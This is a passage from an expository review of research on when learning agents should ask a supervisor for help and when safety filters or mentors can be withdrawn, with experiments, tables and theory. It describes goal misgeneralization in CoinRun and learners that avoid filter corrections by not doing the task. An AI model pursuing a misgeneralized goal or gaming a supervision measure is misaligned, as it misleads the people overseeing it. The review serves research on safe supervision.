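If the expert starts by undoing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, so y is 1 and the threshold falls. If the robot would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the request came too early, so y is −1 and the threshold rises. Otherwise y is 0. The constant β sets the size of the adjustment.

In most of the settings that Zhao and colleagues tested, robots trained this way succeeded more often than robots trained with other gates and the same number of expert actions. This comparison is fairer than the one in the ring task, where the amount of expert data varied. But the threshold changes only after an intervention, so the rule can correct an overconfident gate only if the robot still asks for help sometimes. If the threshold is so high that the robot never asks, it stays too high.

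### Training the decision and pricing the help

The simplest way to produce a help-seeking policy is to tune a threshold on practice tasks. Another is to train the policy on examples of when it should ask. In *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention*, Nguyen, Dey and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to find objects in simulated homes with a limited number of requests for help. Each request produced a short instruction, such as "turn 60 degrees left, go forward 2 steps". During training, a program with access to the map marked when the agent should ask, for example when it had strayed from the shortest path, stayed in one place too long or had no clear preference among its actions. The help-seeking policy learned to reproduce these decisions from what the agent could see and its internal state.

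In unfamiliar homes, the agent succeeded in 34.5% of tasks with this policy, 25.1% when it asked at random, 20.0% when it used all its requests at the start and 6.4% without help. Asking early is a strong baseline for a learner that keeps what it is taught, as in the experiments with advice budgets, but a poor rule for an agent that may get lost later in the same task.

A policy can also learn when to ask for help through reinforcement learning. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures how well language-model agents ask for missing information. Its score combines precision (the share of their questions that were needed) and recall (the share of the needed questions that they asked). The paper reports that reinforcement learning improved both on new tasks. Agents trained only on database queries also asked better questions in software engineering, and vice versa.

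If help is free, an agent trained on reward has no reason to stop asking. Danesh and colleagues therefore subtract a cost from the reward at each step where the expert acts:

r = R − αR̄,

where R is the reward for the action, R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is a price between 0 and 1. Suppose an expert earns 10 points over 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2, and the agent would earn 4 points alone. At α = 0.5, each step of help costs 0.1. If 20 steps of help are enough to raise the total to 10, the agent ends up with 8 points and should ask. If it leaves the expert in control for all 50 steps, it ends up with 5. At α = 1, the same full handover leaves it with nothing. The policy therefore also has to decide when to take control back.

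### YRC-Bench: no method wins consistently

Danesh and colleagues used this reward in YRC-Bench, a benchmark for agents that yield and request control. An agent first masters a set of training tasks on its own. In the test, the tasks are harder or look different, and an expert is available for the first time. The 19 environments include grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms.

A designer without access to the expert cannot directly test a help-seeking policy. The researchers instead simulated the situation on the training tasks, using the trained agent as the expert and a weaker agent, trained on fewer tasks, as the novice. They used this simulation to choose the threshold or other settings for each method.

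They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. This exaggerates the inconsistency somewhat, because several methods were near-duplicates that could take wins from one another, including five confidence scores computed from the same network output. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, was among the strongest methods. Its success means that in many environments, the moments chosen by a confidence score or a novelty detector were no better than random ones.

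To find the weakness, Danesh and colleagues replaced parts of each method with versions that had access to the test tasks. Choosing settings on the test tasks instead of in the rehearsal made little difference in most environments. Replacing the rule with a neural network trained on the test tasks, with the expert present, improved results substantially in 10 of the 19. They conclude that simple threshold rules are too limited, and the experiment supports this, since even the best threshold fell short. But because the network was trained on the test tasks, the experiment does not show that a designer could find an equally good rule without them.

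Some of these networks received the raw observation, while others received only the agent's internal features or its action probabilities. Including the raw observation gave better results in 15 of the 19 environments. The networks trained under the test conditions, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the difference. The internal features seem to lack information about when the agent needs help, or at least to hold it in a form that is hard to use.

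Any trigger based only on the learner's internal state may fail to detect that a new task differs from the training tasks. Training on reward encourages the learner to represent what it needs for the training tasks. If the new task depends on something else, the learner's features may not reflect the difference.

### CoinRun: confident about the wrong goal

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) examined a case where this happens. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to go right. In the test the coin was elsewhere, and the agent often jumped over it and continued to the far wall. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only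 during training.

A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, acted as the mentor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action. The researchers tested five triggers based on the agent's action probabilities, such as how likely its preferred action was and how evenly the probabilities were spread. They ran each on 1,000 levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking for help.

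All five triggers did better than the agent acting alone, even when it rarely asked for help. But most of their requests came at the far wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Asking at random worked significantly better because it spread the mentor's actions over the whole level, so some came before the mistake.

The agent looks certain because its action probabilities measure how strongly its learned policy favours one action, not whether the goal is right. Near the coin, a policy of going right might give 95% probability to jumping over it. At the wall, no action leads any further, and the probabilities spread out. The trigger therefore ranks the harmless moment at the wall as more uncertain than the decisive one at the coin. Changing the threshold doesn't change this order, so a threshold sensitive enough to make the agent ask for help at the coin would also make it ask at the wall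 and at many other points.

Measuring disagreement among several networks might not help either, since all of them could have learned to go right.

Trinh and colleagues also tried a detector for unusual observations. When they applied it to the agent's internal features, it did better than the action-based triggers and about as well as random asking. It triggered requests for help throughout the level, but the researchers found no link between these requests and the coin.

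To find out what a good policy would do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the test levels. The one given the raw image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one given only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had apparently learned to ask near ledges, where coins were often found and where the agent had to judge a jump. They conclude that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all.

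Both policies still outperformed every other method, and even the mentor playing alone. The policy without information about the coin could not recognize the agent's mistake, but it had learned where the mentor's actions tended to improve the result. It could learn this only because it had practised with the mentor on the test levels.

### Predicting whether help will be useful

Most of the triggers described so far are based on predicted failure or the agent's uncertainty, but a likely failure is a reason to ask for help only if the supervisor can prevent it. The table uses invented numbers to compare a rule that asks when the agent's chance of succeeding alone is below 50% with one that asks when help would raise the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points.

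| Situation | Success alone | Success with help | Predicting failure | Predicting benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked path with a way round | 20% | 80% | Asks | Asks |
| Dead end with no way out | 10% | 15% | Asks | Does not ask |
| Junction the supervisor knows | 60% | 95% | Does not ask | Asks |
| Clear corridor | 95% | 96% | Does not ask | Does not ask |

The two rules also respond differently to overconfidence. If an agent overestimates its chances of success with and without help by 20 points each, the difference between them is still correct. If it overestimates only its chance of succeeding alone, it underestimates the benefit of help and asks too rarely under the benefit rule. The benefit rule also needs data on what happened after earlier requests, and these data depend on who helped.

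In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang and colleagues trained an alert policy from such data. Their robot explores tunnel-like areas on its own, and a human operator can redirect it by placing a waypoint on a map. The policy learned from 134 simulated missions. It also learned to predict two scores, one for the robot's progress alone and one for its progress after an intervention.

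The reward for an alert depends on what happens next. If the operator responds and the explored area grows, the policy earns 6 to 11 points, depending on the growth. If the operator intervenes without progress, it loses a point. If nobody responds, the policy gains a point if the robot remains stuck and loses one if it recovers by itself. Progress without an alert earns only one point. The reward measures progress after help without subtracting what the robot would have achieved alone, so it can favour unnecessary alerts. To check for this, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention. Help added 7.7 square metres of explored area on average, which shows that interventions were useful but not that the policy chose the best moments for them.

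An experiment with simulated operators tested the two predictions separately. The table gives the average area explored, in square metres, when the operators behaved like experts or like novices.

| Alert policy | Expert operators | Novice operators |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule for a stuck or slow robot | 199.0 | 189.7 |
| Learned from reward only | 220.2 | 198.6 |
| Also predicts progress alone | 224.5 | 215.9 |
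| Also predicts progress after help | 226.7 | 203.8 |
| Predicts both | 232.0 | 217.0 |

With novice operators, nearly all of the gain over reward alone came from learning to predict the robot's progress. With experts, predicting the benefit of help contributed slightly more. By another measure, the area explored in the ten seconds after an alert, predicting both progress and the benefit of help was clearly best for both groups. The results do not suggest that predicting the benefit of help can replace predicting failure.

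The researchers then tested the policy with 20 participants and a real four-legged robot outdoors. Each participant supervised three ten-minute missions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned policy. Throughout each mission, they also checked objects that the robot had detected.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
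| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per mission | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more than with the fixed rule and raised 37% fewer alerts, and participants reported a lower workload. These differences were statistically significant. Recovery time fell from 14.0 to 11.0 seconds, but this drop was not significant, nor were the differences in trust and in how useful participants found the alerts.

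This is good evidence that a learned alert policy can beat a simple rule with real people, most of whom were novices at supervising robots. It is weaker evidence that the advantage came from predicting the benefit of help, because no mission used a policy that predicted only failure. The missions also didn't test random alerts, the baseline that did so well in YRC-Bench and CoinRun. The robot's navigation system did not learn from the interventions, so the study measured how well the policy rationed help but could not show whether the robot would come to need less of it.

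## Experiments with safety filters and other protective supervisors

A protective supervisor, such as a safety filter or a controller that returns the learner to a safe state, prevents accidents during training. Withdrawing it too early can break a robot or injure someone, but good protection also removes the evidence a designer needs to decide when to withdraw it. If a filter stops every crash, the training record contains no crashes, even if the learner still steers at walls.

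### What the accident rate measures

An accident rate recorded during training with a safety filter depends on both the learner and the filter. In an extreme example from Gadipudi and colleagues, three simulated robots learned to cross an arena with four obstacles, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and a filter meant to prevent collisions. In tests without the filter, 98.3% of episodes included a collision. Every robot still reached its goal, so a trigger based on goals reached would have withdrawn the filter.

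Reward can be just as misleading. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. An agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but still slipped into the lava throughout training. With these rewards, a learner that falls in once in 20 attempts and otherwise reaches the goal would average 0.9, so a trigger set at 0.9 would end its supervision.

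The most direct check is to switch the filter off and test the learner alone. This is easy in simulation, but on a real robot it risks the accidents the filter is meant to prevent.

### Corrections as a competence estimate

A designer can count the episodes in which the filter corrects the policy. Until the first correction, an episode with the filter is identical to one without it. If the filter acts before every possible accident, the share of episodes with at least one correction is therefore an upper limit on the same policy's accident rate without the filter.

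Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, prove a related result. Let κ be the average number of accidents allowed per episode without protection. During protected training, let τ be the allowed number of rescues and κ′ the allowed number of accidents. A policy that meets both training limits is also safe enough without protection if

τ + κ′ ≤ κ.

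In effect, the condition treats every rescue as an accident that would have happened.

Corrections have to be counted per episode, because a filter that corrects few steps can still intervene in most episodes. If a filter corrects 1% of steps at random and an episode lasts 200 steps, about 87% of episodes include a correction. The filter would have to correct only about one step in 20,000 for that share to fall to 1%.

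Correction counts can overstate or understate how much supervision a learner still needs. A cautious filter also corrects harmless actions, so a competent learner may never appear ready to act without it. Random exploration during training adds corrections that the final policy would not need. The count is too low if the filter misses some hazards or if training starts from easier situations than the robot will later face.

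*Safety Filtering While Training* also uses the size of each correction to measure how unsafe the proposed action was. This distinguishes minor corrections from major ones, but a low average can hide a rare, very large correction. The size also depends on the type of filter. Some filters make the smallest change that is safe, while others hand control to a backup controller, whose action may differ greatly from the learner's even when the danger is slight.

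Gadipudi and colleagues relate the size of an error to its consequences. They calculate how far the learner's own action would break the filter's constraint, without running the filter. For robots that control their velocity directly, they prove that a robot starting in a safe state cannot collide if this violation always stays below

αρ,

where ρ is the safety margin around an obstacle and α sets how quickly the filter lets a robot use up its distance from that margin. With a margin of 5 centimetres and α equal to 2 per second, the limit would be 0.1 metres per second. The guarantee requires the violation to stay below the limit in every state that the robot reaches without the filter, including states that it never visited in training.

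A learner can also avoid corrections by not doing the task. When Gadipudi and colleagues penalized robots for approaching obstacles and for needing the filter, robots in the most crowded scenes reached few or none of their goals, because every route passed close to an obstacle. A trigger based on corrections therefore also needs to check whether the learner completes the task.

### Curriculum induction: changing safeguards as the learner improves

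Turchetta and colleagues combine the two tests in a method called CISR. It uses a set of reset controllers, each with its own trigger states. When the learner enters one of these states, the controller moves it to a safe state. An automatic teacher chooses which controller to use at each stage of training. The teacher does not need to know how to perform the task.

The teacher follows a sequence of controllers and moves to the next one when the learner earns a high enough average return and triggers the current controller rarely enough. To find a good sequence and thresholds, the teacher trains one learner after another and uses earlier results to choose what to try next.

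The first test was a version of Frozen Lake, a grid world in which the learner must reach a goal without falling into the water. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. Two soft resets moved the learner back one step, and a hard reset sent it back to the start. With the hard reset alone, learners explored too little to find the goal. With a soft reset alone, they found it but then stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes that would be final in the real task. After training on 30 learners, the teacher chose a soft reset first and a hard reset later. This sequence worked better than any single reset, training without protection, or an earlier method that had to try out the resets anew on each learner.

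The second test was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground. A narrow safeguard kept the craft in a small funnel above the pad, and a wide one gave it more room. The table gives averages for ten learners per method.

| Protection during training | Failures during training | Success afterwards | Failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow throughout | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
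| Wide throughout | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide (CISR) | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |

The learners with the fewest failures during training failed most often afterwards, and vice versa. CISR came close to the results of unprotected training with about 770 times fewer training failures, but its learners still failed in about a tenth of their landings once they were unsupervised.

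CISR changed safeguards according to the learner's progress, but it removed the last one when training ended, whatever the learner's failure rate. The experiments also did not test switching from narrow to wide at a preset time. Such a schedule might have done as well as CISR if it had been tuned on as many learners. CISR's learned rule worked for learners with noisy sensors and learners with a smaller network, though the teacher had trained on neither. It would be useful to know whether a tuned schedule transfers as easily.

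### Scheduling a safety budget

In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) adjust a limit on unsafe behaviour instead of changing the safeguard. Each unsafe step has a cost, and a safety budget caps the total per episode. Training starts with a strict budget and relaxes it towards the level allowed in the final task. The learner always observes how much of its budget remains.

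A preset schedule could raise the budget step by step, but it could not respond if violations increased. Sootla and colleagues propose two ways to adjust the budget during training. One keeps a preset schedule as a reference and corrects the actual budget after each round. If d is the reference budget and c the cost the learner incurred, the error is e = d − c, and the budget changes by

K₁e + K₂ × (sum of recent errors),

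up to a maximum step. With a reference budget of 10 and a cost of 14, the error is −4. If recent rounds were also over budget, the next budget falls.

The other method learns when to raise, hold or lower the budget. Its reward is highest for lowering the budget when costs are well above it, and for raising the budget when costs are well below it. When costs are near the limit, the reward is the same for holding as for raising.

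Sootla and colleagues report that adjusting the budget can reduce violations during training. Because the budget does not block any action, the recorded cost reflects the learner's own behaviour without distortion from a filter. But the violations actually happen, so the method suits simulation better than training where one accident is unacceptable.

### A limit that loosens and tightens

*Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025) used an adjustable filter on a physical one-tenth-scale race car. The learner adds corrections to the steering and speed commands of a conventional controller. If the car's heading differs from the reference line's by more than a limit, the filter switches the learner off and the conventional controller steers the car back.

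The limit rises by a fixed step after a successful lap and falls by the same step after the car leaves the track. This is a reversible competence trigger, but it does not count the filter's interventions, so it relies on an accident rate that the filter has lowered.

After 20 to 33 minutes of training, the car's best lap took 9.26 seconds, compared with 10.41 for the conventional controller alone. Depending on the track, tyres and training run, the car left the track up to five times before completing 20 clean laps, while the conventional controller never did. In most cases, the car slightly clipped a corner. Hildisch and colleagues did not test the car without the adjustable limit or with a preset one, so the lap times do not show how much the rule helped.

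The size of the steps determines how many violations the rule tolerates. Suppose the learner has stopped improving and violates the boundary on a share p of its laps, with all other laps clean. If the limit rises by u after a clean lap and falls by v after a violation, its average change per lap is

(1 − p)u − pv,

which is zero when

p = u/(u + v).

With equal steps, p is 50%. If violations become more common as the limit loosens, the limit therefore settles where half the laps have violations. If the violation rate never reaches 50%, the limit keeps rising until the filter has no effect, even for a car that leaves the track on 30% of its laps.

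For a target of 1%, v/u has to be 0.99/0.01, so the tightening step must be 99 times the loosening step. The table shows the results of applying both rules to invented violation rates.

| Heading limit | Laps with a violation | Average change, 1° up and 1° down | Average change, 1/99° up and 1° down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 1% | +0.98° | 0 |
| 30° | 5% | +0.90° | −0.04° |
| 40° | 20% | +0.60° | −0.19° |
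| 50° | 50% | 0 | −0.49° |

Such unequal steps are hard to use in a short training session. At about 10 seconds per lap, a 33-minute session allows roughly 200 laps, and even if all of them were clean, the limit would rise by only 2 degrees. Raising it by a full degree per clean lap would require lowering it by 99 degrees after each violation. A designer could start with a looser limit, but would then need another reason to believe it was safe, because it takes many clean trials to establish a low failure rate.

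### Dependence on the filter

The training method affects whether a learner can perform without its safety filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* shows this with a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The reward included a penalty for each correction by the filter, equal to a weight times the correction's squared size. The table gives the average return (maximum 250) over five training runs per setting.

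| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the drone could hardly fly the course without its filter. With a penalty weight of 10, it did as well on average without the filter as with it, although its results without the filter varied more. A weight of 1 worked best for a drone that keeps its filter, but a drone trained with that weight could barely fly without it. It therefore helps to decide before training whether the filter will stay.

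The return also does not show that, without the filter, drones from every training method broke the safety constraints. Larger penalties reduced the number of violations, but even the largest did not eliminate them.

Agents do not always come to depend on a safety filter. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents and tested them with and without filters. Agents that balanced a pendulum performed equally well either way. In a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, the success rate fell from 92% with the filter to 34% without it. For agents that received a small penalty for each intervention, it fell from 73% to 46%. In three dimensions, agents with the penalty succeeded 89% of the time with the filter and 92% without it.

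These figures come from one learning algorithm and one type of filter. Even under identical settings, some training runs produced agents that depended on the filter and others did not, so a designer has to test the particular policy that will lose its filter rather than rely on another run's success. Hamilton and colleagues also found that agents became least dependent on filters that used a precomputed safe region and intervened only at the last moment. They suggest that such filters leave the learner more room to explore.

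Penalties worked less well for teams of robots. Gadipudi and colleagues added the reward terms from *CBF-RL* to the crowded task in which 98.3% of unfiltered episodes had included a collision. The share of episodes with a collision fell to 44.0%, but the robots reached only 11.4% of their goals.

Their own remedy has two parts. First, the learner trains on the safe actions that the robots carried out instead of the actions it proposed, so it does not learn to overvalue dangerous proposals. Second, it learns to copy the outputs that the filter calculates for artificial situations where robots are about to collide, which no robot has to enter. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision after the filter was removed, for policies all trained with three robots.

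| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Standard learning, copying the filter | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Learning from executed actions | 8.0% | 100.0% |
| Learning from executed actions, copying the filter | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Copying the filter only | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Learning from executed actions prevented most collisions in the familiar setting but none of the failures in the larger team. Copying the filter helped in both settings. Copying alone was safest with 16 robots, but they reached 92.6% of their goals, compared with 99.6% for the full method.

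The results with three robots show that a designer can prepare for withdrawal by teaching the learner the knowledge built into the filter, instead of waiting until the learner no longer needs it. They do not certify the policy for every team size. Gadipudi and colleagues also tested their policies on small drones without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

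### Keeping the filter

A permanent filter avoids the timing problem, and in theory it need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* considers a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. Its argument has three steps:

1. The filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so any safe policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it.
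2. The filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so whatever the learner proposes, the agent follows a safe policy.
3. The best result with the filter is therefore the same as the best result of any safe policy.

The theorem assumes that a perfect, unchanging filter exists, every episode starts in a safe state, rewards are bounded, and the rules of the environment and the rewards stay the same. It also requires a learning algorithm that converges to a nearly optimal policy. The same filter has to remain in use after training, since the learner may still propose unsafe actions. The result doesn't cover learners with limited training time, and an overcautious filter can permanently rule out the best safe policy.

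The paper tests the idea on a simulated car, using two filters that approximate a perfect one. The first simulates the proposed action, followed by a backup policy, and allows the action only if the car can then stop safely. It prevented all violations in two tasks, with five training runs each. The second relies on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the methods without a filter. Final performance with the filters matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods in both tasks.

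Several studies from 2026 also support using the same filter in training and deployment. In *FAITH (2026)*, a policy that had not trained through the filter performed worse because it had not adapted to the filter's corrections. A new policy trained with an already learned filter did about as well as one trained jointly with its filter, so designers may be able to reuse a filter. *Learning When to Act (2026)* found that control of a simulated quadrotor and of a cart balancing a pole was worse without the shield.

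Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested a safety filter in a game where two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of the field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Robots that trained and played with the same filter won 76.5% of their games and avoided safety violations in 90.0%. Adding the filter to other robots only after training raised their safety rates by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. These robots had not learned to work with the filter, so they kept proposing actions that it had to correct.

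Adding the filter only after training did more harm in a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender. For robots whose training episodes had ended at each safety violation, the filter reduced the win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% and barely changed the safety rate, which was 69.1% with the filter and 69.7% without it. Adding a filter after training can therefore cause a mismatch, much as removing one can.

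Even the robots that trained with the filter broke a safety rule in about one game in ten. On real hardware against a human opponent, they did so in two of ten attacking trials and one of ten defending trials. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes a perfect filter, while the one they used was learned. Designers who keep such a filter still need to measure failures directly, because a hazard that the filter misses causes accidents without adding to the count of corrections.

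## What theory says about stopping help

Experiments show how a withdrawal rule performs on particular tasks, but they rarely cover failures that are both uncommon and permanent. Theorists have studied when a learner can safely stop asking for help if such failures are possible. Basic statistics also shows how often a noisy competence trigger ends supervision too early.

### A model of irreparable mistakes

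Most theory about trial-and-error learning assumes that a learner can make up for any mistake later. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop this assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each of T rounds, their learner observes an input and either acts alone or asks a supervisor, called the mentor, to show the action the mentor would take.

The payoff μ in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided none has happened before. The chance of getting through all the rounds is therefore the product

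μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Small risks matter much more when the probabilities of staying safe in each round are multiplied than when they are averaged. A learner that is safe with probability 99.9% in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. To have a 99% chance, it needs to be safe with probability 99.999% in each round.

The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's own. As the number of rounds T grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help should approach zero. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

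To apply an answer to a new input, the learner needs some link between inputs. The model assumes local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a similar input:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Here m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and L limits how fast the risk can grow with distance. If L is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, using the mentor's action for one input on the other adds at most one percentage point of risk.

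### Why requests cannot fade in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, a learner's worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows if its requests for help become a vanishing share of the rounds. So in the worst case, a learner either keeps asking for help or almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows all of them in advance.

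The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section. The safe action in one section gives no information about the safe action in another. There are far more sections than requests, but far fewer sections than rounds.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests, with L = 1. The learner never asks for help in at least 90% of the sections, so it can only guess there. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

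This worst case has no pattern for the learner to discover, so withdrawal may still work on tasks with more structure. But it shows that a good mentor and similar outcomes for similar inputs are not enough to guarantee that withdrawal will work.

### When requests can fade

The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. There are two versions:

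- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of two actions. The inputs must also be spread out, so that no region is too much more likely than it would be under a uniform distribution.
- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner, even if the learner sees the right answer after each one. This is a stricter condition on the class, but the inputs can then follow any pattern.

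The algorithm gives a weight to each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. In each round it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor and reduce the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
2. Otherwise, pick a policy at random according to the weights and note the action it proposes.
3. Find the most similar stored input for which the mentor chose that action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor and store the answer. If it is close enough, take the proposed action.

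The random requests limit the number of mistakes. The familiarity check limits how harmful each mistake can be, because the learner only takes an action that the mentor chose for a similar input. As T grows, the permitted distance between the two inputs shrinks fast enough that the total risk approaches zero. The familiarity check also triggers fewer requests over time, since only a limited number of well-separated inputs fit into a bounded space.

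Requests for help can still be very common in practice. Their number grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features that describe an input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner would need about 100,000 requests over a million rounds with one feature and 720,000 with ten.

The rate of random requests is lower for learners with longer planned lifetimes, but unlike in an ordinary schedule, it stays the same throughout any one lifetime. The theorem therefore supports asking the mentor for help less often, rather than removing the mentor for good.

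### Actions with lasting effects

The first model scores each action on its own. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting where actions also determine which states come next, and the learner has to earn reward without ever starting over. If one of two untried actions leads to permanent high reward and the other to permanent low reward, the learner has no way to tell them apart without help.

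The extension compares the learner with a mentor that starts from the same state and follows its own path, so a learner that gets trapped cannot score well just because every action in the trap is equally bad. Under assumptions like those of the first model, average regret and the request rate both approach zero. The number of requests now grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 requests in a million rounds with one feature and 530,000 with ten.

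Local generalization depends on how the learner represents its situation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a suitable representation would have to place the two spots far apart. The algorithm needs exact distances, though not the representation itself, and having those distances amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar states.

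That requirement is hard to meet. In the CoinRun experiments by Trinh and colleagues, the agent's internal features apparently did not represent the coin, so distances computed from those features could have made the decisive states look familiar. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar states is still an open problem and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a rule for estimates with a known margin of error. The learner requests advice only if the estimated benefit, minus the margin, is at least as large as the penalty for asking. If the margin is valid, every request is worth the penalty, and each worthwhile request the rule misses would have brought a net gain of less than twice the margin. With a penalty of 2 points, a margin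 of 3 and an estimated benefit of 4, the learner does not ask and misses a net gain of at most 5 points. The guarantee covers individual decisions, not the learner's total reward.

### A pessimistic learner that defers to its mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, base their approach on beliefs instead of distances. Their agent considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it gains experience. It plans for the worst case among the most probable models, including enough of them to cover a set share β of its total belief. With β at 0.95, it ignores only the least probable models, which together hold at most 5% of its belief.

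At each step, the agent decides whether to let the mentor act:

1. Calculate Y, the value of its own best plan in the worst of the models it considers.
2. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculate X, the value of the mentor's policy in that world.
3. Draw a positive random number, Z.
4. Defer to the mentor if X > Y + Z, or if Y is zero.

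Values lie between 0 and 1, and Z can be uniform between 0 and 2. If X is 0.70 and Y is 0.50, the agent has a 10% chance of deferring. If Y later rises to 0.68, that chance falls to 1%.

The agent defers less over time because experience brings its leading models into agreement about what will happen under the policies it follows. The worst case then becomes less pessimistic, and the agent's own plan eventually looks at least as good as the mentor's in any world that remains plausible. Since Z is always positive, the probability of deferring approaches zero. The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

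The safety result depends on the models being free to disagree about actions that nobody has tried. For any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of explosion, one of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the event and then predicts zero reward forever. Experience without the event can't refute this model. If β is high enough for the agent to keep considering it, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent avoids the event or defers.

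Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever causing such an event for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the initial probability of that special model. If w is one in 100,000, reducing the bound to 10% requires a β of 0.999999. The designer does not have to describe the event in advance, but the mentor can still cause it.

A pessimistic agent generally becomes independent but stays cautious about unprecedented actions. With a success counter, by contrast, every success makes withdrawing supervision more likely, even if none of the successes tested a dangerous action.

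This cautious approach requires the agent's set of models to include both the true world and the mentor's true policy, and a set that broad makes the calculations intractable. The proofs also show only that deferral eventually fades, not how long that takes.

### What a timer leaves out

In both theories, the learner can ask for help based on its current situation. A fixed schedule doesn't depend on whether a state is familiar, so the learner gets no help if an unfamiliar state appears after the schedule ends.

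Suppose a delivery robot learns from a mentor for 10,000 steps in dry weather, after which a timer removes the mentor. Snow falls at step 12,000. If the robot's dry-weather habits carry a 1% risk of catastrophe per step on snow, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 snowy steps. With a reliable check for unfamiliar conditions, the robot would ask for help on the first snowy step. A competence trigger based on success in dry weather would fail the same way as the timer if it removed the mentor permanently.

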